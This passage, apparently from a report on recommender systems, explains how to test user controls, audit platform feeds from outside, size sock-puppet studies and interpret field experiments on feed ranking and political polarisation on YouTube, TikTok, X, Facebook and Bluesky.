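To test a control's scope, testers need a written rule for what the user's instruction covers, as in the earlier betting example, and should check every place the platform makes recommendations. If a control works on the homepage but not beside a video, as with YouTube's buttons in 2022, it should fail the test unless the platform tells users about the limit.

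To test strength, testers compare the two groups:

effect = fall in the topic's share with the control − fall in the untouched group

Here are some invented results for a topic that the users asked to exclude:

| | Before | Day 1 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that excluded the topic | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Untouched accounts | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Effect of the control | – | 5 points | 1 point |

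On day 1, the topic's share has fallen by 8 points in the accounts that excluded it. But it has also fallen by 3 points in the untouched accounts, perhaps because a news story ended, so the user control caused only 5 points of the drop. A company that ignored the untouched accounts could advertise a 40% reduction, but the control reduced the topic by about 29% compared with what users would otherwise have seen.

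By day 30, the effect has fallen from 5 percentage points to 1, and with a small sample, the remaining point could be due to chance. The company could still say that users saw a fifth less of the topic than before, but three-quarters of that fall would have happened without the control. If the effect fell steadily over the month, the control would have removed about 90 posts for someone who saw 100 posts a day, compared with 150 if the effect had stayed at 5 points.

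When a control's effect fades, testers should also find out why. They can split the accounts that used the control into two groups, one that then ignores the topic and one that occasionally watches a video about it. If the topic returns in both groups, the instruction probably expired or lost weight over time. If it returns only for accounts that watched the videos, their viewing overrode the instruction. If users are told that a control removes a topic for 30 days, the topic should stay out of both groups' recommendations for that long.

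A control can have side effects, such as removing things the user wanted to keep. Testers can check whether related material and posts from followed accounts become rarer, and what replaces the removed posts. A user who removes crash videos may not be happy if the feed replaces them with crime videos. Testers should also ask people what they expected the control to do, since a statistically significant reduction can still be much smaller than users expected.

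### Making corrections last

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that platforms should treat a deliberate correction differently from ordinary behaviour. He gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep bringing the illness up. Trattner proposes three requirements:

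1. A pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article should not end it.
2. Users should be able to suspend one inferred interest and keep their other preferences. They should still see accounts they follow, and be able to search for the topic.
3. The platform should explain how it chooses recommendations afterwards, including what will replace the missing topic.

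Trattner would still let the system adjust a softer request such as "show less", provided that users understand what it means. This distinction seems sensible because "less", unlike "none for a month", leaves room for judgement.

The first requirement is easy to test, but meeting it fully would require a system that recognises every post on a topic. Classifiers miss some posts and wrongly remove others. Trattner accepts this and suggests that the platform show users how it interpreted their request and let them correct it. A company could also promise a maximum error rate, as in the earlier example of a betting control that lets through at most one post in 1,000.

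Removals should be easy to undo, because people change their minds. Companies might argue that the system should also respond to new behaviour or it will serve users badly, but this is a weak reason to undo removals automatically. Someone who starts watching betting videos during a pause may have changed their mind, or may be struggling to stop. In the crisps model, excluding a topic is like asking the host to move the bowl, and the host shouldn't bring it back just because the guest reaches for it. The app could ask whether the user wants to end the pause, though for betting even that question might tempt them.

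### Controls that most people don't use

Platforms sometimes suggest that users who dislike their feeds can change them. Controls are enough only if users know about them, use them, and get what they asked for.

Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who used YouTube and adjusted the results to match the age and gender of that population. About 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed, and 65% did not know about "Don't recommend channel". Almost everyone knew about the "Dislike" button, which the researchers found less effective than "Not interested". Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. If people with unwanted recommendations were as likely as others to know about the button, about 46% of them had used it.

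That is a substantial minority, but people who have pressed a button once may not use it regularly. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which proposes letting people steer ordinary recommenders with written requests, cites research showing that people rarely use existing controls. The Facebook analysis described earlier similarly found that negative reactions were very rare. Design probably explains part of this low use. On TikTok, users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find "Not Interested". According to Thoughtworks, Mozilla's experiment was also meant to find out whether a more convenient button would increase use.

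Even an effective control has little effect across a platform if few people use it. Suppose 5% of users exclude a topic and see 84% less of it, roughly the reduction for cooking on TikTok. If everyone had been seeing the same amount, total exposure to the topic would fall by only 4.2%. The company could achieve more by changing the default ranking so that everyone saw 5% less.

DiResta and Kramer write that there is "tremendous power in default settings". They don't measure it, but the platforms' own experiments suggest they are right. In the 2020 test described earlier, people spent much less time on Facebook after it gave them a chronological feed they had not asked for. Defaults matter on MySky too, since users who never open the settings get the mix of engagement and constructiveness its developers chose.

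This is a strong argument against relying on controls to prevent widespread harm, especially to children, who may not recognise a problem or know where to find the settings. Trattner likewise writes that better controls can't replace safe defaults. Users still need controls even with safe defaults, because a ranking that suits most people may show betting posts to someone recovering from an addiction, and only that person can tell the platform to stop.

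Feedback from the few people who use controls can also improve the default for everyone else, as it did when Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of posts to predict what other people would dislike. A company can test for this benefit by measuring whether feeds improve for people who have never used a control.

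## Auditing a recommender from outside the company

The researchers who tested the buttons on YouTube and TikTok could not inspect either company's model or logs. They carried out algorithmic audits, which test a system by giving it inputs and analysing its outputs. The audits that accounting firms do for platforms are mostly compliance audits, which check whether a company's documents, procedures and controls meet stated rules. An algorithmic audit can reveal problems that no document mentions, but what it can reveal depends heavily on how the auditors collect their data.

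### Choosing a method to fit the question

Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines*, sort audits by purpose. Some look for harms that nobody has reported yet. Others work out which inputs affect a ranking, examine how the interface steers people, or measure how much an algorithm adds to a known risk. To measure a risk, auditors need to decide what outcome to record, what to vary, what else could explain a difference and what to compare the result with. They can then choose a way of collecting data:

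| Method | Question it suits | What it can't show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | How does the system respond to a certain behaviour? | How many real users behave that way | Software, phones and replacing banned accounts |
| Browser extension | What does the platform show these people? | What people see in phone apps | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their data |
| Donated records | What did real people watch over several months? | What they would have watched with a different ranking | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their data |
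| Researcher data access | How common is a type of content, and how far does it spread? | How the system personalises feeds, unless the data include this | Dependence on the platform |
| Audit led by affected users | What harms have experts missed? | How common those harms are | Time, payment and skilled organisers |

Sock-puppet accounts give auditors the most control, because the auditors script everything the accounts do. They also take more work than they appear to. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that an attempt to repeat earlier audits took about nine person-months. One earlier team had published incomplete code, and another team's link no longer worked. TikTok banned five of the new accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there.

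The researchers also requested the accounts' data from TikTok under EU data protection law. The records matched almost everything the accounts had watched, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts whose owners used only the website. An auditor using the website could therefore conclude that likes hardly affect the ranking when TikTok had never registered them. Testing the phone app avoids this problem but costs more. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 21 accounts at a time, each on a separate phone, and reset every phone each week.

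Browser extensions and donated records let auditors study how a recommender treats real users. Milli and colleagues used an extension to compare two rankings of tweets, and Mozilla used one to assign YouTube's buttons at random. But volunteers may differ from other users. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes a German project that collected YouTube recommendations about the 2021 federal election. The project recruited people through public channels, so it reached some groups more easily than others. Small groups also give imprecise results. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* found that, for 51 far-left participants, the ranking amplified posts by their far-left friends by 21.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 42.6%.

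Researchers who get their data from the platform depend on its cooperation. Audits of YouTube became common mainly because its API, an official channel that lets software request data, made them easy. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that the API no longer supports such studies. Even a working API may return data that differs from what users see, so Meßmer and Degeling advise comparing its output with other data.

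The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets transparency, user-choice and risk duties for online platforms, gives approved researchers a right to request data. Researchers also cite the DSA to defend methods that platforms forbid. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) argue that the DSA allowed them to break TikTok's terms of service by running automated accounts, because they were studying a systemic risk.

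### From a general worry to a measurement

"TikTok harms young people's mental health" is too broad to test. Meßmer and Degeling propose four steps for turning such a worry into something auditors can measure:

1. **Plan.** Find out what the platform tries to maximise, who uses it and which separate recommenders it runs. Involve people with different kinds of knowledge, including representatives of those it might harm.
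2. **Define scenarios.** For each scenario, name the affected party, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect on society. Then decide which scenarios to test first.
3. **Develop measurements.** List ways to test the scenario, and rank them by how much they could detect and how difficult they would be. Carry out the best ones.
4. **Evaluate.** Compare the results with the scenario, recommend changes, and publish enough detail for others to repeat the audit.

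In Meßmer and Degeling's main example, someone in their early twenties is going through a personal crisis, and TikTok's "For You" feed exposes them to too many videos that describe or show self-harm. The wider effect would be a worsening mental health crisis among young adults. Meßmer and Degeling advise against scoring scenarios by multiplying probability by severity, because they consider such numbers too subjective. They use just two priority levels, "normal" and "high", and a rare harm can be high priority if it is irreversible.

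Each measurement covers only part of this scenario. Counting self-harm videos on TikTok would show how common they are but not who sees them. Sock-puppet accounts could show how quickly the feed responds to someone who lingers on videos about depression, but not how that person feels. A survey of 1,000 users could measure their feelings, but users don't know what caused their recommendations. Meßmer and Degeling suggest that the count and the survey together might be enough. That seems optimistic, since neither would test whether the feed responds to what a person watches.

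Auditors evaluating a fix also need to check that it reduced the harm and not just the measured amount. If TikTok banned certain hashtags, an audit that counted those hashtags would show an improvement even if people had switched to new ones.

The procedure includes sock-puppet tests and also allows conventional techniques such as code reviews and document analysis. Solarova and colleagues object that it still relies on the conventional techniques, but this applies only to auditors who choose those weaker methods.

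### Designing a test for rabbit holes

A rabbit hole forms when a feed responds to someone's viewing by showing them more and more of a narrow or harmful kind of video. To test the self-harm scenario, auditors could create two groups of accounts with the same age, location and early history. The test accounts watch every video about depression to the end and skip the rest. The control accounts watch the same number of videos, chosen at random. If the test accounts then see more self-harm videos than the control accounts, watching the depression videos is the likely cause. But several design choices can change the result.

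Auditors have to give each account a persona, meaning the interests and habits that its script imitates. Pecher and colleagues ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website. Some started by watching videos about both cooking and a polarising topic, and their feeds soon showed mostly cooking. Others started with only the polarising topic but also watched any cooking videos that appeared later. In this second group, politics made up about 60–80% of the feed for accounts that started with US politics, but only six climate change videos appeared during the whole test for those that started with climate change. A persona with one initial interest can therefore produce a rabbit hole that a more varied persona would not, but this depends on the topic.

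Auditors also need to check that the training worked, because they could otherwise mistake failed training for a neutral feed. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that only watched partisan election videos did not get meaningfully personalised political recommendations. In the main study, the researchers checked about 60 recommendations per account after training, without playing the videos, so that the check would not count as more viewing.

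Control accounts show how much feeds differ by chance. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, two accounts that did the same things at the same time had feeds with an average hashtag similarity of only 10%. Auditors who compared one test account with one control could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the test account's persona.

The length of the test can reverse the result. When Pecher and colleagues started accounts on flat-earth videos alone, the feed at first showed them more and more of these, but cooking videos began to dominate after five days. An audit that stopped on day four would have found a growing rabbit hole, while one that measured only the end of the 15 days would have found none. When accounts in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* liked videos on chosen subjects, the share of such videos fell for about the first 1,000 videos and then rose sharply.

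Auditors then have to label the videos. Pecher and colleagues collected more than 80,000, too many to label by hand, so they used a language model. On videos that the researchers had labelled themselves, the model identified the topic correctly 95–98% of the time. But when harmful videos are rare, false alarms can still outnumber correct flags, as with the detector for manipulated listings. People should therefore check a random sample of the labels without knowing which group each video came from.

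Auditors should fix their measure of drift before seeing any data, because different measures can support different conclusions. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* compared the feeds of accounts in different countries. When the researchers measured the share of hashtags two videos had in common, feeds from different countries were only about a tenth as similar as feeds within the US. When they counted two videos as similar if they shared even one hashtag, the figures were much closer, at about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the US.

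*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) measured how much variety the recommendations lost. By that measure, children's videos caused deeper rabbit holes than alt-right ones. This is a reasonable definition for some purposes, but a feed full of cartoons is not the harm in the self-harm scenario. A more suitable measure would be:

drift = self-harm share of the test accounts' last 50 videos − self-harm share of the control accounts' last 50 videos

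The auditors should also state in advance how many videos each account will see and how much drift would count as a rabbit hole.

### How many accounts the test needs

Suppose the auditors want to be able to detect a rise in harmful videos from 5% in the control group to 10% in the test group. If every video were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

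Here *p*₁ is 0.05 and *p*₂ is 0.10. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 videos per group.

As in the betting example, though, items in the same feed are not independent, since an account that sees one self-harm video is more likely to see another. The auditors can allow for this by multiplying the number of videos by:

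1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of videos per account and ρ is the correlation between videos within an account. With 50 videos per account and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each group now needs about 1,490 videos, or 30 accounts.

Collecting more videos from each account is a poor substitute for adding accounts. With 200 videos per account, the auditors would still need 24 accounts per group, and no number of videos would bring this below 22. The number of accounts needed also depends heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.05, they would need 94 accounts per group with 50 videos each. A small pilot can help estimate the correlation.

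Auditors should also expect to lose some accounts. Of the 567 runs Ibrahim and colleagues conducted on TikTok, 323 succeeded. At that rate, those who need 30 usable accounts per group should start with about 53. Many audits are much smaller. Pecher and colleagues had four accounts for each combination of topic and opinion, so one unusual account could greatly affect a result.

### Two YouTube studies that seem to disagree

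Two large studies of YouTube seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, found that the recommendations led to a growing share of extremist, conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found that the recommender, if anything, made people's viewing more moderate. The findings differ mostly because the studies made different comparisons.

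| | Haroon and colleagues | Hosseinmardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 videos from one of five political groups, 30 seconds each | 60 videos that a real person had watched |
| Logged in | No | Yes |
| Behaviour afterwards | Followed "up next" for 20 videos | Followed recommendations for 60 videos |
| Comparison | Earlier recommendations in the same trail | What the real person watched next |
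| Main finding | Problematic channels rose from 1.2% to 2.5% of recommendations by the tenth video | Bots watched less partisan videos than the real person |

Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), an earlier version of the study, explains that they could not create that many Google accounts, but that YouTube can also personalise recommendations through cookies. On average, 36% of the puppets met at least one problematic channel along the trail of recommendations, with rates of 40% for very right-wing puppets and 32% for centrist ones. But the average political slant of the right-wing videos that very right-wing puppets watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. Depending on which measure they saw, a reader could conclude that the problem was widespread or that it hardly existed.

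There were more than enough puppets to detect a rise from 1.2% to 2.5%, which would take about 116 accounts per group under the assumptions in the earlier example. The labels were probably a bigger source of error. The share of problematic channels fell after the tenth video, and Haroon and colleagues think this is likely because their lists did not include the channels that appeared later.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues took viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users and selected 125, deliberately including many from people who watched far-right videos. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. Of the other three, one followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations, one picked sidebar recommendations at random, and one picked homepage recommendations at random. The difference between what the first bot and the other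 three watched was small for centrist users and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but stayed on the homepage longer.

Both main findings can be true at the same time. Suppose 10% of the videos a far-right viewer chooses are problematic, and the share rises from 1.2% to 2.5% as the viewer lets YouTube choose instead. The recommendations get worse, but the viewer still sees fewer problematic videos than they would have chosen.

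The comparison with real viewing is better for testing whether YouTube makes committed partisans watch more extreme videos, while Haroon and colleagues' design is better for testing whether YouTube shows problematic channels to people who have never watched them. Neither fully reproduces how people use the site, because people choose among recommendations, and someone might consistently click on the most extreme one. The real viewing histories also don't purely reflect preference, since people may have found some of those videos through YouTube's recommendations.

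The studies also leave open whether YouTube favoured one political side. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing bias, while *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots, each with its own account, and found a left-wing bias. None of these audits can show how recommendations affected anyone's opinions, because they used scripts instead of human viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments with human participants, which suggest that brief exposure to slanted recommendations does little to polarise people.

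### Twitter's own control group

Twitter could make a comparison that outsiders could not. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a reverse-chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, who included Twitter employees, compared these users with a sample of those who had the ranked feed. They studied tweets by politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020, using this measure:

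amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw a party's tweets ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

Amplification is 50% if 30% of users with the ranked feed see at least one of a party's tweets, compared with 20% of users with the chronological feed. The ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries. The largest gap was in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

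The researchers found no significant link between party and amplification for individual politicians. This can happen because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from one party each reach a different 10% of users in the chronological feed, so the party reaches 20%. The ranking doubles each politician's reach to 20%. If their audiences still don't overlap, the party reaches 40% and its amplification is 100%. If half of each politician's audience also sees the other's tweets, the party reaches only 30% and its amplification is 50%.

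This study has big advantages over sock-puppet audits because it used real people and Twitter assigned them to ranked or chronological feeds at random. But people with chronological feeds still saw tweets that others had found in ranked feeds and shared, which probably made the measured effect too small. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the system changed during the experiment. The results don't explain why the ranking favoured certain parties, and outsiders could not repeat the experiment without Twitter's cooperation.

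### What recent audits add

All three studies describe systems that the companies have since changed, and more recent audits have concentrated on TikTok. Ibrahim and colleagues collected data over 27 weeks of the 2024 US election campaign and registered their study before analysing the data. They trained some accounts on Democratic videos and others on Republican videos, kept a neutral group, and recorded more than 280,000 recommendations. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side than Republican accounts did. Most of the imbalance came from attacks. Videos attacking the account's own party appeared at a rate of 14.2% for Democratic accounts and 5.8% for Republican ones.

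The researchers tested whether popularity could explain the imbalance, using 48 models based on figures such as likes, comments, plays and followers. The imbalance was much larger than these models predicted. Its cause is still unclear, partly because the training videos came from different kinds of accounts. Eight of the 12 Democratic sources were official accounts of office holders, while the Republican sources were more often independent creators, so TikTok may have responded to the type of account as well as to the politics. The labels were also incomplete, because the researchers relied on transcripts and only 23% of the unique videos had one in English.

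In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues found the opposite lean. They ran four accounts that watched left-wing and right-wing videos equally. On a scale from −1 (all political videos left-wing) to 1 (all right-wing), the feed moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. They suggest that political events in the US may partly explain this. The two audits also used different methods to train the accounts, and one used the phone app while the other used the website. The results therefore don't establish that either lean is a permanent feature of TikTok.

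The effects of users' actions can also change. An earlier TikTok audit found that following an account affected recommendations most. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated that audit about three and a half years later and found that watching had the strongest effect. The difference may be a real change or a result of the missing likes and follows on the website. Audit results should therefore come with their date and method, and regulators who want to know whether a fix worked need audits that repeat the same test regularly.

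Recent audits of other platforms show how easily a conclusion can go beyond the evidence. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compared how often parties' politicians appeared in the "For You" feed with how often they posted. It used only two sock puppets and acknowledges that some parties' posts may simply get more likes and reposts. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that YouTube Shorts moved towards highly engaging videos faster than YouTube's recommendations for longer videos did, and called the Shorts algorithm "much more dangerous". But moving faster towards engaging videos doesn't show that an algorithm is more dangerous, and both algorithms favoured less angry and more joyful videos.

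### Audits led by affected users

Researchers decided what to look for in all these audits, but users sometimes notice problems that researchers would not think to test. Panigutti and colleagues describe how users of the travel site Booking.com noticed that it seemed to inflate low review scores, tested this by submitting different scores, and then warned others in their reviews. Such tests are rarely systematic, but they can give researchers a specific claim to check.

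Researchers can also organise this process. For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues held three workshops with 21 people recruited through a university campus. The participants examined search results rather than a social media feed, but the task of judging what a ranking puts first is similar. They compared a keyword search with a neural model and discussed how each could affect what people believe and how it represents different groups, which raised concerns that a standard accuracy score would miss.

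The participants were less good at detecting manipulation. The neural model gave much better results than keyword search for some searches, with a perfect NDCG of 1 for "famous doctor" compared with 0.09. As participants came to trust the model, they examined its results less critically and failed to notice when the researchers had manipulated a ranking. They said a meaningful audit would require information about the documents being searched, how the model ranked them and how to challenge a result. Affected users can therefore help auditors decide which harms to test, but their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that a ranking is sound.

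## Running field experiments on what a feed does to its users

Sock-puppet accounts can show that a feed serves more angry posts, but not whether those posts make people angrier. Comparing people who already use different feeds doesn't answer that question either, because they differ in other ways. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that X users who had chosen the chronological feed were more likely than others to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). If the two groups also disagreed about politics, the feed might not be the reason. Before-and-after comparisons are little better, since events can shift everyone's opinions in the meantime.

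A field experiment avoids both problems by randomly assigning real users to different rankings. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, and they live through the same events. If they later differ by more than chance can explain, the ranking is the likely cause.

### Choices to make before the test

Researchers who want to test a feed need someone to change its ranking. The company that runs the feed can do this for any user on any device. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to work with academics on such tests, as UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) describes. In these partnerships, academics depend on the company for access and for information about what else it changes during the test.

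Researchers can also run experiments without the platform's cooperation by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes how the extension captures the feed, reorders or edits the posts, and displays the result. This method works only in a browser, not in a phone app. The extension also receives only the posts the platform has already picked, so it can't choose from the full pool of candidates.

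A few networks let outsiders supply whole feeds. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes an experiment in which 2,000 Bluesky users received one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. After the election, users of an engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts than users of a chronological one.

The comparison feed determines what the experiment tests. Comparing a company's feed with a chronological one tests its whole ranking at once, whereas comparing it with a version that differs in one respect tests only that difference. Browser extensions slow the page down, so both groups need the same delay.

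The test has to last long enough for people to get used to the new feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry evidence that this takes about three months.

Researchers should register the outcomes in advance, because anyone who measures twenty things can expect about one to look significant by chance. All four studies below measured affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement with their policies. The usual tool is a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

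gap = warmth towards own party − warmth towards the other party

Finally, researchers have to allow for people who drop out. Suppose 100 people try a new feed. Half have a gap of 60 degrees and half a gap of 20, so the average is 40. If the feed annoys the strongest partisans and ten of them quit, the average among the rest is 37.8. Polarisation seems to have fallen by 2.2 degrees, although nobody's feelings have changed. The real effects in these studies are about that size, so researchers should compare how many people, and what kinds of people, left each group.

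### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, while others kept the normal ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. They used Facebook 20% less and Instagram 10% less. But the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

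In a 2024 comment on this study, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues questioned its comparison group, the people who kept Facebook's normal ranking. Around the election, Meta had made temporary emergency changes to that ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes had reduced the misinformation the comparison group saw. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

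This is a serious objection to generalising from what people saw. It weakens the result on attitudes less, because the assignment was random and the two groups still had very different feeds. The study shows that replacing Facebook's ranking as it worked in late 2020 did little to people's attitudes within three months. A harsher everyday ranking might have produced a different result, but the criticism doesn't show that it would have. Independent researchers face the same risk, since a platform can change its ranking during their experiments without telling them.

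### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Switching users to a chronological feed changes hundreds of things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one, without X's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

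Their extension sent each participant's "For You" feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile. They made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

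The researchers ran two experiments in parallel in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed them. Everyone's feed stayed the same for the first three days. Over the next seven, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one experiment's treatment group, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other experiment, they added hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics to the treatment group's feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed.

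| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger while using X (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using X (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Each result measured after the experiment is uncertain on its own. The 95% confidence interval for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. But two separate experiments are unlikely to have both moved feelings in the expected directions by chance, and the in-feed surveys are consistent with both results. About 74% of participants said they had not noticed any effect from the extension, so few are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

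The changes in anger and sadness didn't show up in the follow-up survey. The researchers asked about warmth only the day after the experiment ended, so they can't say how long that change lasted.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's ranking algorithm as the company ran it in the summer of 2023. X already let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers didn't need a browser extension to change what people saw. They randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people, 76% of whom had been using the ranked feed before the experiment.

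The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the ranking on for people who started with the chronological feed, and of switching it off for those who started with the ranked feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk where the result is significant at the 5% level.

| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
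| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25% of those who moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who moved were also more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky (41%, compared with 33%). Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

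Gauthier and colleagues think switching the ranking off does not reverse its effect because the ranking changes whom people follow. The ranked feed contained 27% more posts by political activists than the chronological feed and 58% fewer by news organisations. Among people who moved to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. When someone switches the ranking off, the chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts they followed while it was on, so part of the effect remains.

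The evidence for each step is reasonable, but users weren't randomly assigned their starting feeds. Those who had actively chosen a chronological feed may react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the difference between switching the algorithm on and off, but it can't rule out differences in personality. A cleaner test would randomly assign new users their first feed.

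These results also describe a ranking that X has since replaced.

### Five rankings over six months

Stray and his colleagues tested five rankings that were meant to be "prosocial", for example by promoting constructive posts. They chose two themselves and selected the other three through a competition. A browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September or October 2024 to February 2025. It also recorded the time they spent there minute by minute, whereas most surveys of this kind rely on people's memory.

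Keeping participants was difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and they form the sample. Only 3,739 completed the last survey, in January. Completion rates were similar with and without a changed feed, so partisans leaving the study are unlikely to explain the results, though similar rates can't completely rule this out.

The table gives effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk again marks significance at the 5% level. The last column summarises answers to four questions, including whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly.

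| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a conservative defending abortion rights | −0.020 | −0.064* |
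| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

On the thermometer, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from around 40. Stray and colleagues point out that this would undo two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation. It is also less than 4% of the gap. The registered index, which adds a question about having friends in each party, was significant at the 5% level, but the thermometer result alone was not.

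This table can't show which ranking works best. A study has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times the size of its standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if the study were repeated. For a single ranking the standard error was 0.017 to 0.019, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or larger. Even the difference between Add News and Diverse Approval could easily be chance. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also reports that the researchers can't tell the rankings apart. All five estimates point the same way, though, which is mildly encouraging.

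The researchers also registered ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for testing that many would require a p-value below 0.005 for each.

The polarisation result, at roughly 0.02, would fail that test, but the experience result, at roughly 0.002, would pass. The evidence that these rankings made people's time online slightly worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation. The researchers suggest that the experience may have been worse because political news about the other side is unpleasant to read, and because the team had no chance to refine the rankings with users first.

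Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general, by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. They also found no significant effect on knowledge of the news, even from Add News, which was meant to inform people.

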